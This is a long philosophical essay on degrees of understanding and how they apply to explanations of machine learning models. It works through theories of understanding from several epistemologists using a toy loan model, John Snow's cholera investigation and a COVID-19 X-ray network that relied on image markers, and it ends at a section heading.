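# Degrees of understanding and the explanation of machine learning models

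## What it means to understand a subject, and what an explanation of a model is

To understand a subject such as a war, a climate or a piece of software is to grasp how its parts are connected, and one person can do this better than another. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, largely neglected understanding until the end of the twentieth century. Computer scientists now have reason to care about it too, because machine learning produces models that work well but that hardly anyone can understand. A subfield called explainable AI (XAI) tries to explain these models. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) says that the goal of such an explanation is to produce understanding in the person who receives it, and that researchers know little about what forms this understanding takes or how to measure it.

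### Three kinds of understanding

*Types of understanding* (Baumberger, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of understanding, starting from the grammatical forms English speakers use to ascribe it. Propositional understanding goes with a "that" clause, as in "the traveller understands that the train leaves in an hour". Explanatory understanding goes with a "why" clause, as in "the householder understands why the house burned down". Objectual understanding goes with a noun phrase and covers a whole field, topic or system, as in "the mechanic understands car engines".

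Propositional understanding matters least here. Baumberger argues that it is just knowledge that something is so, and people often say "I understand that" only to soften a statement, as in "I understand that you are angry with me". Objectual understanding requires much more. In his main example, someone who understands global warming can say not only why the average temperature has risen, but also what effects the rise will have, how burning fossil fuels and clearing forests contribute to it, how far emissions are likely to climb and how the changes will differ across the globe.

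Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, proposes that objectual understanding reduces to something like a large amount of explanatory understanding put together. Baumberger raises two objections. First, a person could hold many separate explanations without seeing how they fit into one account. Second, some understanding seems to involve no explanations at all. Eighteenth-century biologists, for example, classified animals without explaining them, yet their classes revealed real similarities and let them predict whether a newly found animal would be warm-blooded. It is debatable how much those biologists understood. The first objection seems harder to answer, and it applies to anyone who has collected explanations of many individual outputs of a computer model.

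### Why a stock of facts is not enough

A student can memorise facts from a textbook and understand very little. In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm (2011) describes a man who learns from a reliable fire chief that faulty wiring burned down his house. The man now knows that the wiring caused the fire, but if he cannot see how faulty wiring could start a fire, he still does not understand why the house burned down.

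He is usually said to lack a grasp of the connection, but "grasp" is a metaphor that needs explaining. Baumberger, adapting a proposal by the philosopher Alison Hills, explains it in terms of abilities. A person who understands why the house burned down can, to some extent, explain how the fire depended on the wiring, infer from the state of the wiring that a fire would occur or was likely, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases in which the wiring or the outcome was different. Grasping an account, in this sense, means being able to use it. Grimm notes that science teachers are familiar with students who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration but often fail when they have to apply it on a test.

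A person can also know the facts about a whole subject without understanding it. For example, someone may know that temperatures and greenhouse gas concentrations have risen, along with every other important fact about the climate, but not know that the gases are the main cause of the warming.

Three philosophers did most to bring this contrast into epistemology. Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding is worth more than its parts, unlike knowledge, which is worth no more than parts such as truth and justification. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, a review of his 2003 book, gives his definition of understanding as a body of information together with a grasp of the explanatory connections in it. Linda Zagzebski thought that attending to knowledge alone had made the theory of intellectual virtue lopsided. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering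 Understanding*, also held that what people understand, such as a car, a piece of music or someone's character, often lacks the form of a statement, and that diagrams and mental images may capture it better than sentences.

Catherine Elgin came to the topic through science and art, because she thought a theory of knowledge could not account for their achievements. *Education and the Advancement of Understanding* (Elgin, 1999) criticises a well-known list of facts that every fourth grader should know, which she finds slightly silly. In her view, understanding is holistic in that it lies in how a person's commitments support one another, and methods, standards and categories count as much as facts. *An Anatomy of Understanding* (Elgin, 2023) adds that science relies on models and idealisations that depart from the truth, so understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs. Other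 philosophers contest this claim.

Understanding may still be a kind of knowledge. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* reports that many philosophers, from Aristotle to most recent philosophers of science, hold this view, and that they typically take understanding to be knowledge of causes. Their dispute with those who disagree is narrower than it looks, because both sides can agree that knowing a list of unconnected facts is not enough for understanding. Berit Brogaard, for example, equates understanding a subject with knowing it, but she includes in that knowledge how the facts relate.

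Most of them also agree that understanding comes in degrees. As Baumberger observes, it hardly makes sense to say that one person knows better than another that it is raining, but people routinely compare how well others understand something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that they do so whenever they choose whom to ask for advice or instruction. They also ascribe understanding without mentioning degree, as when a teacher says that a pupil understands fractions. Baumberger notes that a climate scientist's understanding can exceed a novice's in breadth, depth and accuracy, and philosophers including Elgin have proposed longer lists of dimensions.

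Buschmeier and colleagues illustrate degrees of understanding with a seven-line program that prints the song about ninety-nine bottles on a wall. Someone with a shallow comprehension of the program can say that it prints the song and that certain lines repeat while a counter stays above zero. Someone with a deeper comprehension also understands how the repeated lines lower the counter and so end the repetition, and may notice that the program will wrongly print "1 bottles". The ability to change the program also comes in degrees, since a beginner can make the song start at seventy-seven but fixing the grammar takes more skill.

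### The feeling of understanding

Good explanations often make people feel that they understand something, but so do many bad ones, including conspiracy theories. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the philosophy of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, worried about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he granted that a poor explanation may resolve someone's perplexity and give "a sense of having attained some understanding". He thought that science needs accounts of the world that people can test, and that finding an account satisfying does not test it.

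Hempel wrote repeatedly that scientific explanation aims at understanding, as Hu (2021) points out in *Hempel on scientific understanding*. By understanding he meant the insight that an event is an instance of a general pattern in nature, which he distinguished from a sense of familiarity. Hu is correcting the usual account, in which Hempel excluded understanding from the philosophy of science. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) gives roughly that account, saying that Hempel and his allies took understanding to be subjective, a mere by-product of explanation, because it requires someone who understands. Hu also suggests how Hempel could have kept explanation objective while making understanding its goal. An explanation would count as good if it gave understanding to an ideal scientist, someone who can tell whether its statements are true, follow its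 reasoning and apply its laws elsewhere. Hu concedes that Hempel never made this argument himself.

J. D. Trout later went further than Hempel, arguing that appeals to understanding are irrelevant to the theory of explanation and possibly dangerous. People have felt sure that they understood how black bile causes melancholy or how the zodiac governs their fortunes, though neither does. de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, responded by defending a notion of understanding that depends on the person and still bears on what that person has good reason to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his central move was to separate understanding, which depends on skill, from the feeling of understanding, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *Understanding in Machines and Humans*, a Brain Inspired podcast episode with de Regt, describes this skill as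 being able to explain something using a theory and to see roughly what the theory predicts without doing the calculation.

This answers Hempel's worry fairly well. Skills belong to particular people, so an explanation may give understanding to some readers and not others. Yet whether a reader has the skill is a question of fact. The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar point in 1962, when he said that understanding can be tested objectively and that examinations test it all the time.

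Some philosophers still give the feeling of understanding a role. Zagzebski claimed that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. Stephen Grimm finds this puzzling for most of what people want to understand, since reflection alone cannot reveal whether force and mass relate as Newton described. Trout's examples also seem to contradict Zagzebski's claim directly. They are compatible with a weaker view, held by Peter Lipton and Grimm, that the "aha" experience has some epistemic value, since a feeling can be useful evidence even if it is often wrong. Still, it would be unwise to rely much on the feeling when judging explanations of models. A user who calls an explanation clear is reporting a feeling, and Buschmeier and colleagues warn that an explanation can produce a false impression of understanding.

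### What a trained model is

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Developers choose the general form of the function and collect examples, but they do not write the rule that links inputs to outputs. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that should reduce the error on the examples. A trained model is the function with its parameters fixed at the values they had when training stopped.

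Anyone who has a copy of such a model can print out every parameter and repeat every step of the computation, most of which is multiplication and addition. One obstacle to understanding the model is its size. At one number per second, a person would need more than three thousand years to read a hundred billion parameters without stopping.

Reading the printout faster would hardly help. A programmer who writes seven lines of code names the counter and puts the condition where others can see it, but a parameter with the value 0.0137 has no label, and no one chose it for a reason that could be looked up. In a large neural network, the kind of model behind current language and image systems, a single parameter usually affects a great many outputs, and each output depends on an enormous number of parameters. How the network handles a given feature of the input depends on how these parameters work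 together. Someone who reads the printout is therefore like the person who knows every important fact about the climate but cannot connect them.

Suppose a lender uses a model small enough for anyone to grasp as a whole. It has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a stable income, has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not), and lives in a favoured postcode. The model approves a loan if the applicant has a stable income and meets at least one of the other two conditions. It therefore approves three of the eight possible combinations of inputs.

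| Stable income | Guarantor | Favoured postcode | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The example is invented and far simpler than anything that needs an explanation in practice. But one table describes the model completely, so readers can check any explanation of it line by line.

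### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of a model is a means of understanding the model, so understanding the explanation is different from understanding the model. Baumberger points out that one can understand phlogiston theory, an abandoned theory of combustion, without understanding combustion through it. Similarly, a person can fully understand an explanation without understanding the model any better, if the explanation misrepresents the model. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the agreement between an explanation and what the model does or computes.

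Many current methods produce post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate procedure run after training. One such explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of a more complex one. The researcher runs the complex model on many inputs and fits something readable, such as a short list of rules, to the recorded outputs. Some surrogates imitate the model on all inputs, while others do so only on inputs close to a particular case. For the loan model, the rule "approve anyone with a stable income" would be a surrogate, and it gives the right output for seven of the eight applicants.

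A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. Some methods remove or alter a feature and record how the output changes, while others calculate how sensitive the output is to a slight change in each feature. For a photograph, the features may be pixels, and the attribution can be shown as a heat map over the picture. For a loan application, the attribution would have three numbers, one each for income, guarantor and postcode.

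A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input, usually as close as possible to the real one, for which the model would have given a different output. For the applicant who has a stable income but neither of the other two advantages, the explanation might be that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had had a guarantor. The applicant can act on this explanation, but it leaves out most of the rule.

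Example-based explanations present cases instead of numbers or rules. The cases may be typical members of a class, training examples that resemble the input, or training examples that strongly influenced the output. A refused applicant might see the details of several similar applicants whom the model also refused, and would have to work out what they have in common.

A circuit is a part of a neural network's internal computation that researchers have identified as carrying out a particular task. To find one, they typically switch off or overwrite some of the network's internal values and check whether its performance on the task changes. This method requires access to those internal values, whereas the others described so far can mostly work from the model's inputs and outputs alone. If the loan model were a network, a circuit analysis might locate one component that detects whether the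 applicant has a guarantor or a favoured postcode, and another that combines the result with income.

Language models allow one more kind of explanation because they produce text. A user can ask the model to write out reasoning before its answer or to justify the answer afterwards. The result reads like a person's account of how they reached a decision. It is easy to obtain and takes no technical training to read. But the same network generates this account, which can be plausible without describing the computation that led to the answer. If a language model handled the loans and cited the missing guarantor when refusing an applicant, the lender would still have to check by other means whether the postcode had affected the decision.

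## Four dimensions of understanding, and rival ways to measure its degree

A lender with two explanations of the loan model will want to know which one gives a loan officer a better understanding of it. That depends on what makes one understanding better than another, which philosophers disagree about. Some measure how much of the truth a person knows, while others measure what the person can do with that knowledge. They also disagree about whether to start from perfect understanding and ask how far short of it a person falls, start from the least that counts as understanding and build up, or do neither.

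### A network of commitments

According to Elgin's *Models in Scientific Understanding*, a person understands a topic when they reflectively endorse a connected network of commitments about it. The network must be in reflective equilibrium, be based on fact and respond to evidence. It must also let the person draw inferences about the topic, argue about it and perhaps act on it.

The commitments include definitions, values and goals as well as facts and methods, as Malfatti (2020) explains in *Introduction to the topical collection "True enough?"*, an overview of work on Elgin's 2017 book *True Enough*. A doctor's understanding of epidemics, for example, includes beliefs about particular outbreaks and a view of what counts as a case and which kinds of evidence to trust. Elgin calls the whole network of commitments an account.

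A person can endorse an account without believing all of it. Elgin borrows the philosopher L. J. Cohen's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means being ready to use it as a premise. People can accept claims they know to be untrue, as when an astronomer treats a planet as a point with no size. Acceptance therefore fits the view she defends in *Understanding and The Facts* (2007) that understanding is not factive, meaning that it does not require truth.

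People accept plenty of bad accounts, so acceptance needs a standard, and Elgin's is reflective equilibrium. A person starts with claims and methods that already seem reasonable and finds that some of them conflict. They then revise, giving up some claims or methods, until the rest are consistent and support one another. The result must also be at least as reasonable as any available alternative. Malfatti gives the example that accepting Thucydides' history might help someone understand how the Peloponnesian War turned out, while accepting the prophecies of the Pythia, the oracle at Delphi, would hardly help.

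An account could meet this standard and still be badly wrong. According to Malfatti, Christoph Baumberger and Georg Brun argue that equilibrium is not enough for understanding a subject through a theory. The person must also be able to use the theory, and the theory must fit the facts. This objection seems right, but it applies mainly to Elgin's shorter formula in *True Enough*, that understanding consists in accepting an account in reflective equilibrium. The longer definition already includes both requirements.

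Elgin thinks that using an account takes know-how, by which she means acting because of the rules of a practice and not merely in line with them. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, retells her example of a driver from Kansas who visits New York City, where the law forbids turning right at a red light. The driver has never heard of this law but waits at every red light because the traffic frightens her, so she complies with the law without knowing how to obey it. Gordon objects that experts sometimes show know-how by doing what no existing rule covers, as Ulrich Salchow did in 1909 when he introduced a new jump to competitive figure skating. This is a good objection to tying know-how to rules, but the driver example still shows that someone can behave correctly for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding.

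### Four ways to understand an outbreak better

Readers of Elgin can distinguish four dimensions along which this kind of understanding improves: breadth, depth, facticity and weighting. In a passage of *True Enough* that Gordon quotes, she describes understanding as commitment to a "comprehensive, systematically linked body of information", which suggests breadth and depth. Her demand that this information rest on fact suggests facticity. Weighting is less obvious in her definitions, but it fits her remark that models help by filtering and organising large amounts of information, since filtering requires treating some facts as more important than others.

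Some philosophers call weighting "significance" and facticity "factivity." The second term can be confusing, because Elgin denies that understanding is factive. She can still hold that one account fits the facts better than another, because facticity is a matter of degree.

A cholera outbreak in the London district of Soho can illustrate all four dimensions. It killed more than six hundred people in the late summer of 1854, and the physician John Snow traced it to a public water pump in Broad Street.

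Suppose two students both know that most of the dead lived near the pump and drank from it. One also knows about cases that look like exceptions. Workers at a brewery close to the pump stayed healthy because they drank beer, and a widow miles away in Hampstead died because she liked the taste of the Broad Street water and had it brought to her. If both students connect what they know to the water equally well and neither is mistaken about anything, the student who also knows about the apparent exceptions has the broader understanding.

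Two other students both know that a baby fell ill in the house beside the pump, that the house had a cesspool with crumbling brickwork, and that people who drank from the pump began to die. The first knows these only as separate facts, while the second sees how each led to the next: the baby's mother emptied the water from soiled nappies into the cesspool, sewage seeped through the brickwork into the well, and bacteria in the water released a toxin in the drinkers' guts that dehydrated them. The second student's understanding is deeper. Depth is harder to isolate than breadth, because tracing the causes further nearly always means learning some extra facts.

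Two inspectors of the time could differ in the facticity of their understanding. One thinks foul air from the drains spread the disease, as most officials then believed, and the other thinks water did. Both accounts cover the same deaths, link filth to illness through an equally detailed chain of steps, and treat the filth as the main cause, but the second fits the facts better. It need not be right about everything to do so. Snow could not have named the bacterium, yet his account was still far closer to the truth than the foul-air theory.

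Finally, two readers both know that the parish removed the pump handle on 8 September, that new cases had been falling for days by then, and that many residents had already fled. When asked how to stop an outbreak, the first reader always talks about the handle. The second mentions it but gives more weight to the residents' flight. The second reader's weighting is better, because Snow granted that attacks had already fallen so far that nobody could tell whether removing the handle made a difference.

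Weighting seems worth distinguishing from facticity, though the line between them is blurred. One could object that weighting is only a part of facticity, since "removing the handle ended the outbreak" is a doubtful claim. But the first reader need not make that claim. They might agree with everything the second reader says and still think first of removing the handle when planning for the next epidemic. People show how they weight facts partly through what they attend to and act on, so a list of the statements they accept may not reveal their weighting.

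### Measuring from the top down

Other philosophers think that a single ideal can replace such a list. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, starts from the idea that someone who knows everything about a phenomenon understands it as well as anyone could. He divides the truths about a phenomenon into its description and its story. The Earth's description includes its size, shape and composition. Its story covers how it relates to other things, such as its position in the solar system and its path around the sun. He calls the two together the full account.

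Knowing the full account is not enough for understanding. Kelp imagines someone who watches a sample turn blue litmus paper red and knows four things: that applying the sample turned the paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the sample was acidic, and that the paper turned red because the sample was acidic. We would normally say that this person understands the event fairly well. But if they learned each fact from a different informant in a different language, and have not yet put the facts together, they understand very little, even though they know all four languages. Learning more facts in the same way would not help, even facts about how the first four are connected.

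Kelp therefore also requires the person's knowledge to be "well-connected", meaning that their beliefs rest on one another in the way that the facts explain and support one another. In the litmus case, the person must base their belief that the sample was acidic on their knowledge that it turned the paper red and that only acids do that. Maximal understanding is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge, and a person's degree of understanding depends on how close they come to it. We can say outright that someone understands when they know enough for the task that matters in the context.

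Kelp is tempted to identify comprehensiveness with breadth and connectedness with depth, but he does not work the idea out. Weighting has no obvious place in his account. Someone with maximal understanding would know how important each factor was, so the gap appears only below the maximum, but everyone's understanding falls there. If two people know equally many truths about the Soho outbreak, but one knows about the water and the other knows the victims' shoe sizes, the first is surely closer to full understanding. To say so, Kelp would need to explain why some truths bring a person closer than others, which the notion of distance does not do by itself.

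Kelp also disagrees with Elgin about the ideal itself. He describes an omniscient being that cannot draw inferences, make predictions or do anything else with what it knows. He thinks this being would understand everything, provided its knowledge was well-connected, and concludes that understanding does not require abilities. Elgin claims that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand patterns in moving fluids or animal populations. If she is right, someone can know every detail and still gain understanding from a simplification that brings out a pattern. It is hard to know what to say about omniscient beings, but Elgin's view fits human beings better, since a person who had read every parameter of a neural network would still want something simpler.

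Kelp's argument is stronger when he discusses a case from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. A dyslexic student may understand the material as well as anyone in the class and yet fail the tasks teachers normally use to judge understanding. Kelp asks whether the student knows enough that they would succeed if they also had the other skills the task requires. This test connects understanding with performance without treating every failure as a lack of understanding.

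### The best explanation as the ideal

Khalifa also measures understanding against a maximum, but he defines the maximum differently. On his view, someone understands a phenomenon maximally if they know the best explanation of it, and lesser understanding is better the closer it comes to giving the benefits of that knowledge. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, observes that Khalifa deliberately lists no dimensions of his own and leaves scientific practice to determine which explanation is best.

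Kelp argues that a person can know the best explanation of something and still come to understand it better. Suppose a teacher tells a student the correct explanation of why heavy and light bodies fall with the same acceleration. Later the student hears Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster, and cannot say which is right. The student then learns from Galileo's thought experiment that Aristotle's view leads to a contradiction. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two together should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because they weigh more. The student now seems to understand falling bodies better than at the start, although the explanation they know is the same.

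Khalifa answers that knowing an explanation already involves being able to rule out its rivals, since otherwise the person has only made a lucky guess. On this view, the student did not know the explanation before meeting Galileo's argument. Kelp replies that people often know explanations because a reliable source told them, without having considered any rival. This seems right about the student's first lesson, so the objection stands. Galileo's argument gave the student a reason to dismiss the alternative, and Khalifa's measure does not count that gain.

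The choice of ideal is connected to Khalifa's claim that objectual understanding reduces to explanatory understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig had argued against this reduction. As Baumberger reports his argument, people can understand some phenomena that have no explanation. Chance events are natural examples. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing explains why a particular radium atom decayed at noon and not an hour later, yet physicists understand radioactive decay very well.

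Khalifa could reply that this understanding consists of explanations of other things, such as why half of a large sample of radium decays in about sixteen hundred years. He has also argued that whenever someone understands something without an explanation, there is a correct explanation that would let them understand it better. Baumberger points out that even if this is true, it shows only that good understanding needs explanations, and a lower degree of understanding might not need them. Full understanding of something is also plausibly the best understanding that it allows, so the lack of an explanation for an event need not prevent someone from fully understanding it.

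Kvanvig's case therefore counts against the idea that knowing an explanation is always the ideal. It is weaker evidence that someone could understand a whole subject without explanations, since the physicist who understands decay knows many of them. Baumberger's earlier objection, that a person can hold many explanations without seeing how they fit together, looks stronger here. A reductionist would have to treat the fit between explanations as one more explanation, and Kelp's litmus example suggests that this would not work. His observer could learn that further explanation too, in yet another language, and still fail to connect it with the others.

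### Where an account of degrees should start

Baumberger sorts all such accounts by their starting point. Kelp and Khalifa describe maximal understanding and measure how close a person comes to it. Other philosophers first say what it takes to understand something at all and then describe how understanding can improve beyond that minimum. Baumberger favours a third strategy, which is to say what it is to understand something to a certain degree without fixing a minimum or a maximum.

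His main argument against starting from the minimum is a dilemma, which he applies to a later proposal by Stephen Grimm. Grimm holds that young children and some animals have a basic understanding because they reliably grasp how one thing depends on another. A dog that has learned to open a gate by lifting the latch might qualify. Adults can improve on this and reach what Grimm calls reflective understanding, which includes being able to put the dependence into words. But nothing in the minimum concerns putting things into words, so it is unclear why the adult has a better understanding rather than the dog's understanding plus a separate verbal skill.

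Grimm could avoid this by including every dimension in the minimum, but then he would face the other half of the dilemma. If people must do reasonably well on all the dimensions to understand anything, the standard is too demanding, and the dog, the child and many adults fail it. If he relaxes the standard and allows that in some contexts people understand despite failing on some dimensions, he has given up on a fixed minimum and adopted the third strategy.

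The first half of the dilemma may be weaker than Baumberger suggests. A knife doesn't need a comfortable handle to be a knife, but we count the handle towards the knife's quality, rather than as a separate benefit, because we know what knives are for. A philosopher who starts from the minimum could make a similar argument about understanding, but would need to explain what understanding is for, and that would already be most of an account of degrees.

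Baumberger has a milder objection to measuring understanding against a maximum. He doubts that the same kind of maximum applies in every context. A simple model is best for someone who wants to see the basic mechanisms of global warming, while someone who needs reliable projections for one region will want a detailed model, so it is unclear what single ideal both are approaching.

### Accuracy, inference and reasons

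Wilkenfeld's account is an example of the direct strategy. In 2013, he first proposed that people understand a thing if they have a mental representation of it that they can adjust in small ways to draw useful inferences about it. Kelp objects with the example of someone who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived on the floor of the Indian Ocean. They can adapt the story to new questions and correct small slips in it, but they understand no more about the evolution of elephants than before.

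In 2015 Wilkenfeld measured understanding along two dimensions, the accuracy of a person's representation and the good inferences the person can draw with it. He argues for including accuracy with an example from the sixteenth century, when an astronomer who followed Ptolemy and put the Earth at the centre could predict the positions of the planets better than one who followed Copernicus, and probably found the older theory easier to use. If only usefulness mattered, the follower of Ptolemy would have understood the planets better. Wilkenfeld finds this absurd, though Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers are willing to accept it. Baumberger improves the example by imagining a moment when both theories were equally easy to use and predicted equally well. It then seems clear that the Copernican understood the planets better, and the only remaining explanation is that the Copernican theory answered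 better to the facts.

In later work Wilkenfeld tied understanding to compression. Roughly, one person understands a subject better than another if they can generate more useful and accurate information about it from a shorter description. On this account, a sailor who can work out the tides from the position of the moon understands them better than one who has memorised a year of tide tables.

If the elephant story is false, its inaccuracy explains why the storyteller doesn't understand how elephants evolved. But Kelp adds that the story might, by an incredible coincidence, be true. The storyteller would then have an accurate representation and could draw good inferences from it, yet it still seems wrong to say that they understand. They have no reason to accept the story, and Wilkenfeld's two dimensions do not include reasons.

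Baumberger adds them. His definition says that a person understands a subject by means of a theory only if they are sufficiently committed to the theory. Given enough commitment, how well they understand the subject depends on three things:

1. how well the person grasps the theory;
2. how well the theory answers to the facts;
3. how well justified the person's commitment to the theory is.

"Theory" here includes diagrams, historical narratives and computer models, so an explanation of a machine learning model would also count. Baumberger offers the definition as an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for an exact concept that replaces a vague one. An explication should stay reasonably close to ordinary usage, but it can be acceptable despite a few counterexamples if it proves useful.

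He supports each dimension by comparing two people who differ on that dimension alone. For grasp, he takes two climate scientists who can run the same model and interpret its results. One of them can also tell, without running the model again, roughly how the results would change if some component were different, and so understands the climate better. For the second dimension, he compares older climate models, in which researchers mostly set greenhouse gas concentrations by hand, with newer ones that simulate the carbon cycle and other processes that determine those concentrations. He thinks the newer models improve understanding even if their near-term predictions are no better.

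To illustrate the role of justification, Baumberger imagines two scientists who use the same model equally well. One relies on colleagues' judgment of the model, while the other can personally check how well it fits the data and the rest of climate science. The second understands the climate better. Justification here includes whether the theory is consistent, how well it fits the evidence, whether it has virtues such as simplicity and broad scope, and whether the person can judge all this for themselves. Baumberger is not sure that every part matters to understanding. If two models differ only in how much data supports them, he finds it less clear that one gives a better understanding.

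Commitment works differently from the other three. A person needs enough of it to understand anything by means of the theory, but further commitment does not improve the understanding. A zealot understands a theory's subject no better than a calm supporter does. In earlier work with Brun, Baumberger treated commitment as another dimension, and the change seems an improvement.

Two cases challenge the requirement. In the first, from Wilkenfeld, a scientist called Richard works out a correct model of how a failed seal caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. Before he can publish it, a cover-up misleads him into thinking the model is probably wrong. Wilkenfeld thinks Richard still understands the explosion. Baumberger answers that the model makes the explosion understandable to others, but that Richard, who no longer uses it to explain anything, does not understand the explosion through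 it.

Gordon raises a harder case against Elgin. Stella is a university professor who teaches evolution brilliantly and knows the evidence for it, but rejects it because of her religious faith. It is not obvious that she fails to understand evolution, since, unlike Richard, she uses the theory all the time. One could say that she accepts the theory for teaching and explaining, even though she does not believe it, and that this is enough commitment. Gordon considers this kind of reply on Elgin's behalf and rejects it. But it may work for Baumberger, who ties acceptance to particular purposes and says that a scientist can accept a model for one kind of projection and reject it for another.

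### Choosing an account for explanations of models

The accounts overlap more than their definitions suggest, and some of them capture a dimension only indirectly.

| Account | Breadth | Depth | Facticity | Weighting | Grasp | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgin | yes | yes | yes, without requiring truth | yes | part of the definition | part of the definition |
| Kelp | yes, as comprehensiveness | yes, as connectedness | only known truths count | no | no, though tasks set the threshold | through knowledge |
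| Khalifa | left to science | left to science | the explanation must be correct | left to science | not separately | through knowledge |
| Wilkenfeld | through the range of inferences | through the kinds of inference | yes, as accuracy | no | yes, as good inference | no |
| Baumberger | within fit to the facts and justification | within grasp and justification | yes | within fit to the facts | yes | yes |

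Baumberger explains fit to the facts as similarity between the theory and its subject, drawing on an account by Michael Weisberg in which some features count for more than others. A theory that misses an important feature is therefore less similar to its subject than one that misses a trivial feature. This weighting covers what the theory leaves out, but it is less useful for assessing a person who has a good theory and dwells on the wrong part of it, like the reader who always talks about the pump handle.

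The choice of measure matters even for the three-input loan model. Suppose a loan officer receives the surrogate "approve anyone with a stable income", which is right for all but one kind of applicant. On Kelp's account, the officer cannot know that this is the model's rule, because it is not, and gets credit only for knowing nearby truths, such as that the rule is usually right. On Elgin's account, the rule itself can contribute to the officer's understanding if it brings out something important about the model. Khalifa would look at the explanations the officer can give. The officer cannot correctly explain why the model refuses an applicant with a stable income but no guarantor or favoured postcode, since the surrogate would approve that person. Wilkenfeld would credit the officer with a mostly accurate representation that supports many good inferences, and on his later view the rule's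 brevity would also count in its favour.

Now suppose two officers have the same surrogate. One has compared it with the model's output for all eight kinds of applicant and knows where it fails. The other took it from the vendor and assumes it is always right. On Baumberger's account, the first officer understands the model better, even before either meets the applicant for whom the surrogate fails. This is a good reason to include justification. Someone who assesses an explanation only by its content, or only by the predictions people make with it on ordinary cases, could easily miss the difference between these officers.

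Elgin's dimensions have a different advantage, which is that they help the developer see what to repair. Suppose one explanation of the loan model leaves out the postcode, and another mentions all three inputs but suggests that the guarantor matters most. Baumberger would find that both lack fit to the facts. On Elgin's dimensions, the first also lacks breadth and the second has poor weighting. It therefore seems sensible to judge the content of an explanation by breadth, depth, facticity and weighting, and to ask separately how well the recipient grasps it and what reason they have to accept it. Combining the accounts does lead to some double counting. Completeness, for instance, is a matter of breadth, but it is also one of the virtues that Baumberger lists under justification.

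Measuring from the top down is also impractical for a large neural network. For the loan model, one can say exactly how far an officer's knowledge falls short of the full table, but nobody has a full account of such a network, which is why people want explanations of it. They can still compare degrees of understanding. Baumberger cites a later remark by Kelp that judgements about who understands better are often simpler and more reliable than judgements about whether someone understands at all. An assessor may be able to tell which of two explanations leaves the same officer better able to say what the network will do and why, long before anyone can say how much there is to understand.

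## Deciding what is to be understood: one decision, the model, or the world

Comparing two explanations only makes sense if both are for the same person and about the same thing. Baumberger's definition includes a person, a subject and a theory, and all three can vary. Before assigning a degree of understanding, an assessor therefore has to decide who is to understand what, and through which representation, such as a set of rules or a heat map.

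The person matters because people start with different knowledge. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) points out that nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist. He complains that many researchers nevertheless build explanations that suit themselves. The representation matters too. In an experiment Páez cites, 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. He notes that the study was small and used very simple formats.

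The subject probably causes the most confusion, because people often ask about a model when they want to know about the world.

### One X-ray network and three subjects

In 2021, DeGrave and two colleagues showed that deep neural networks could learn to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays for the wrong reasons. Oh and Jin (2026) retell the case in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training. But heat maps showing which regions most affected the output highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality marker (a letter that shows which side of the body is which) as well as the lungs.

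To check that the marker mattered, the researchers swapped it between a positive and a negative image. The output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so details that differed between the sources predicted the diagnosis. At new hospitals, where those details no longer predicted it, the networks lost about half their performance.

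Suppose a radiologist receives a heat map for one patient, and its brightest spot is on the marker. The map is fairly good for understanding this one prediction because, if it is faithful, it picks out the factor that mattered most. It is shallow, since it doesn't show why the marker's letter should affect the output, but a sentence about where the training images came from would fix that.

If the radiologist wants to understand the network as a whole, the same map is much less useful because it covers only one image. It doesn't show whether the network relies on the marker for every patient or what the network does when there is no marker.

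The map is useless for understanding the disease, since the letter has nothing to do with the infection. Someone who took the bright spot for a sign of illness would understand the disease less well than before. A textbook chapter on COVID-19 would give a far better understanding of the disease but almost none of the network.

| Representation | This prediction | The whole network | The disease |
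|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of one X-ray | identifies the main factor, but shallow | very narrow | useless or misleading |
| Short rules fitted to the network's outputs | helpful if the rules agree with the network on this image | broad but approximate | at most suggests ideas to test |
| Textbook chapter on COVID-19 | very little | very little | broad and deep |

Everyday questions often don't make clear which of these subjects they are about. "Why did this patient come out positive?" can be a question about the network or about the patient's lungs, and a hospital may need both answers.

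### Understanding a model through a surrogate

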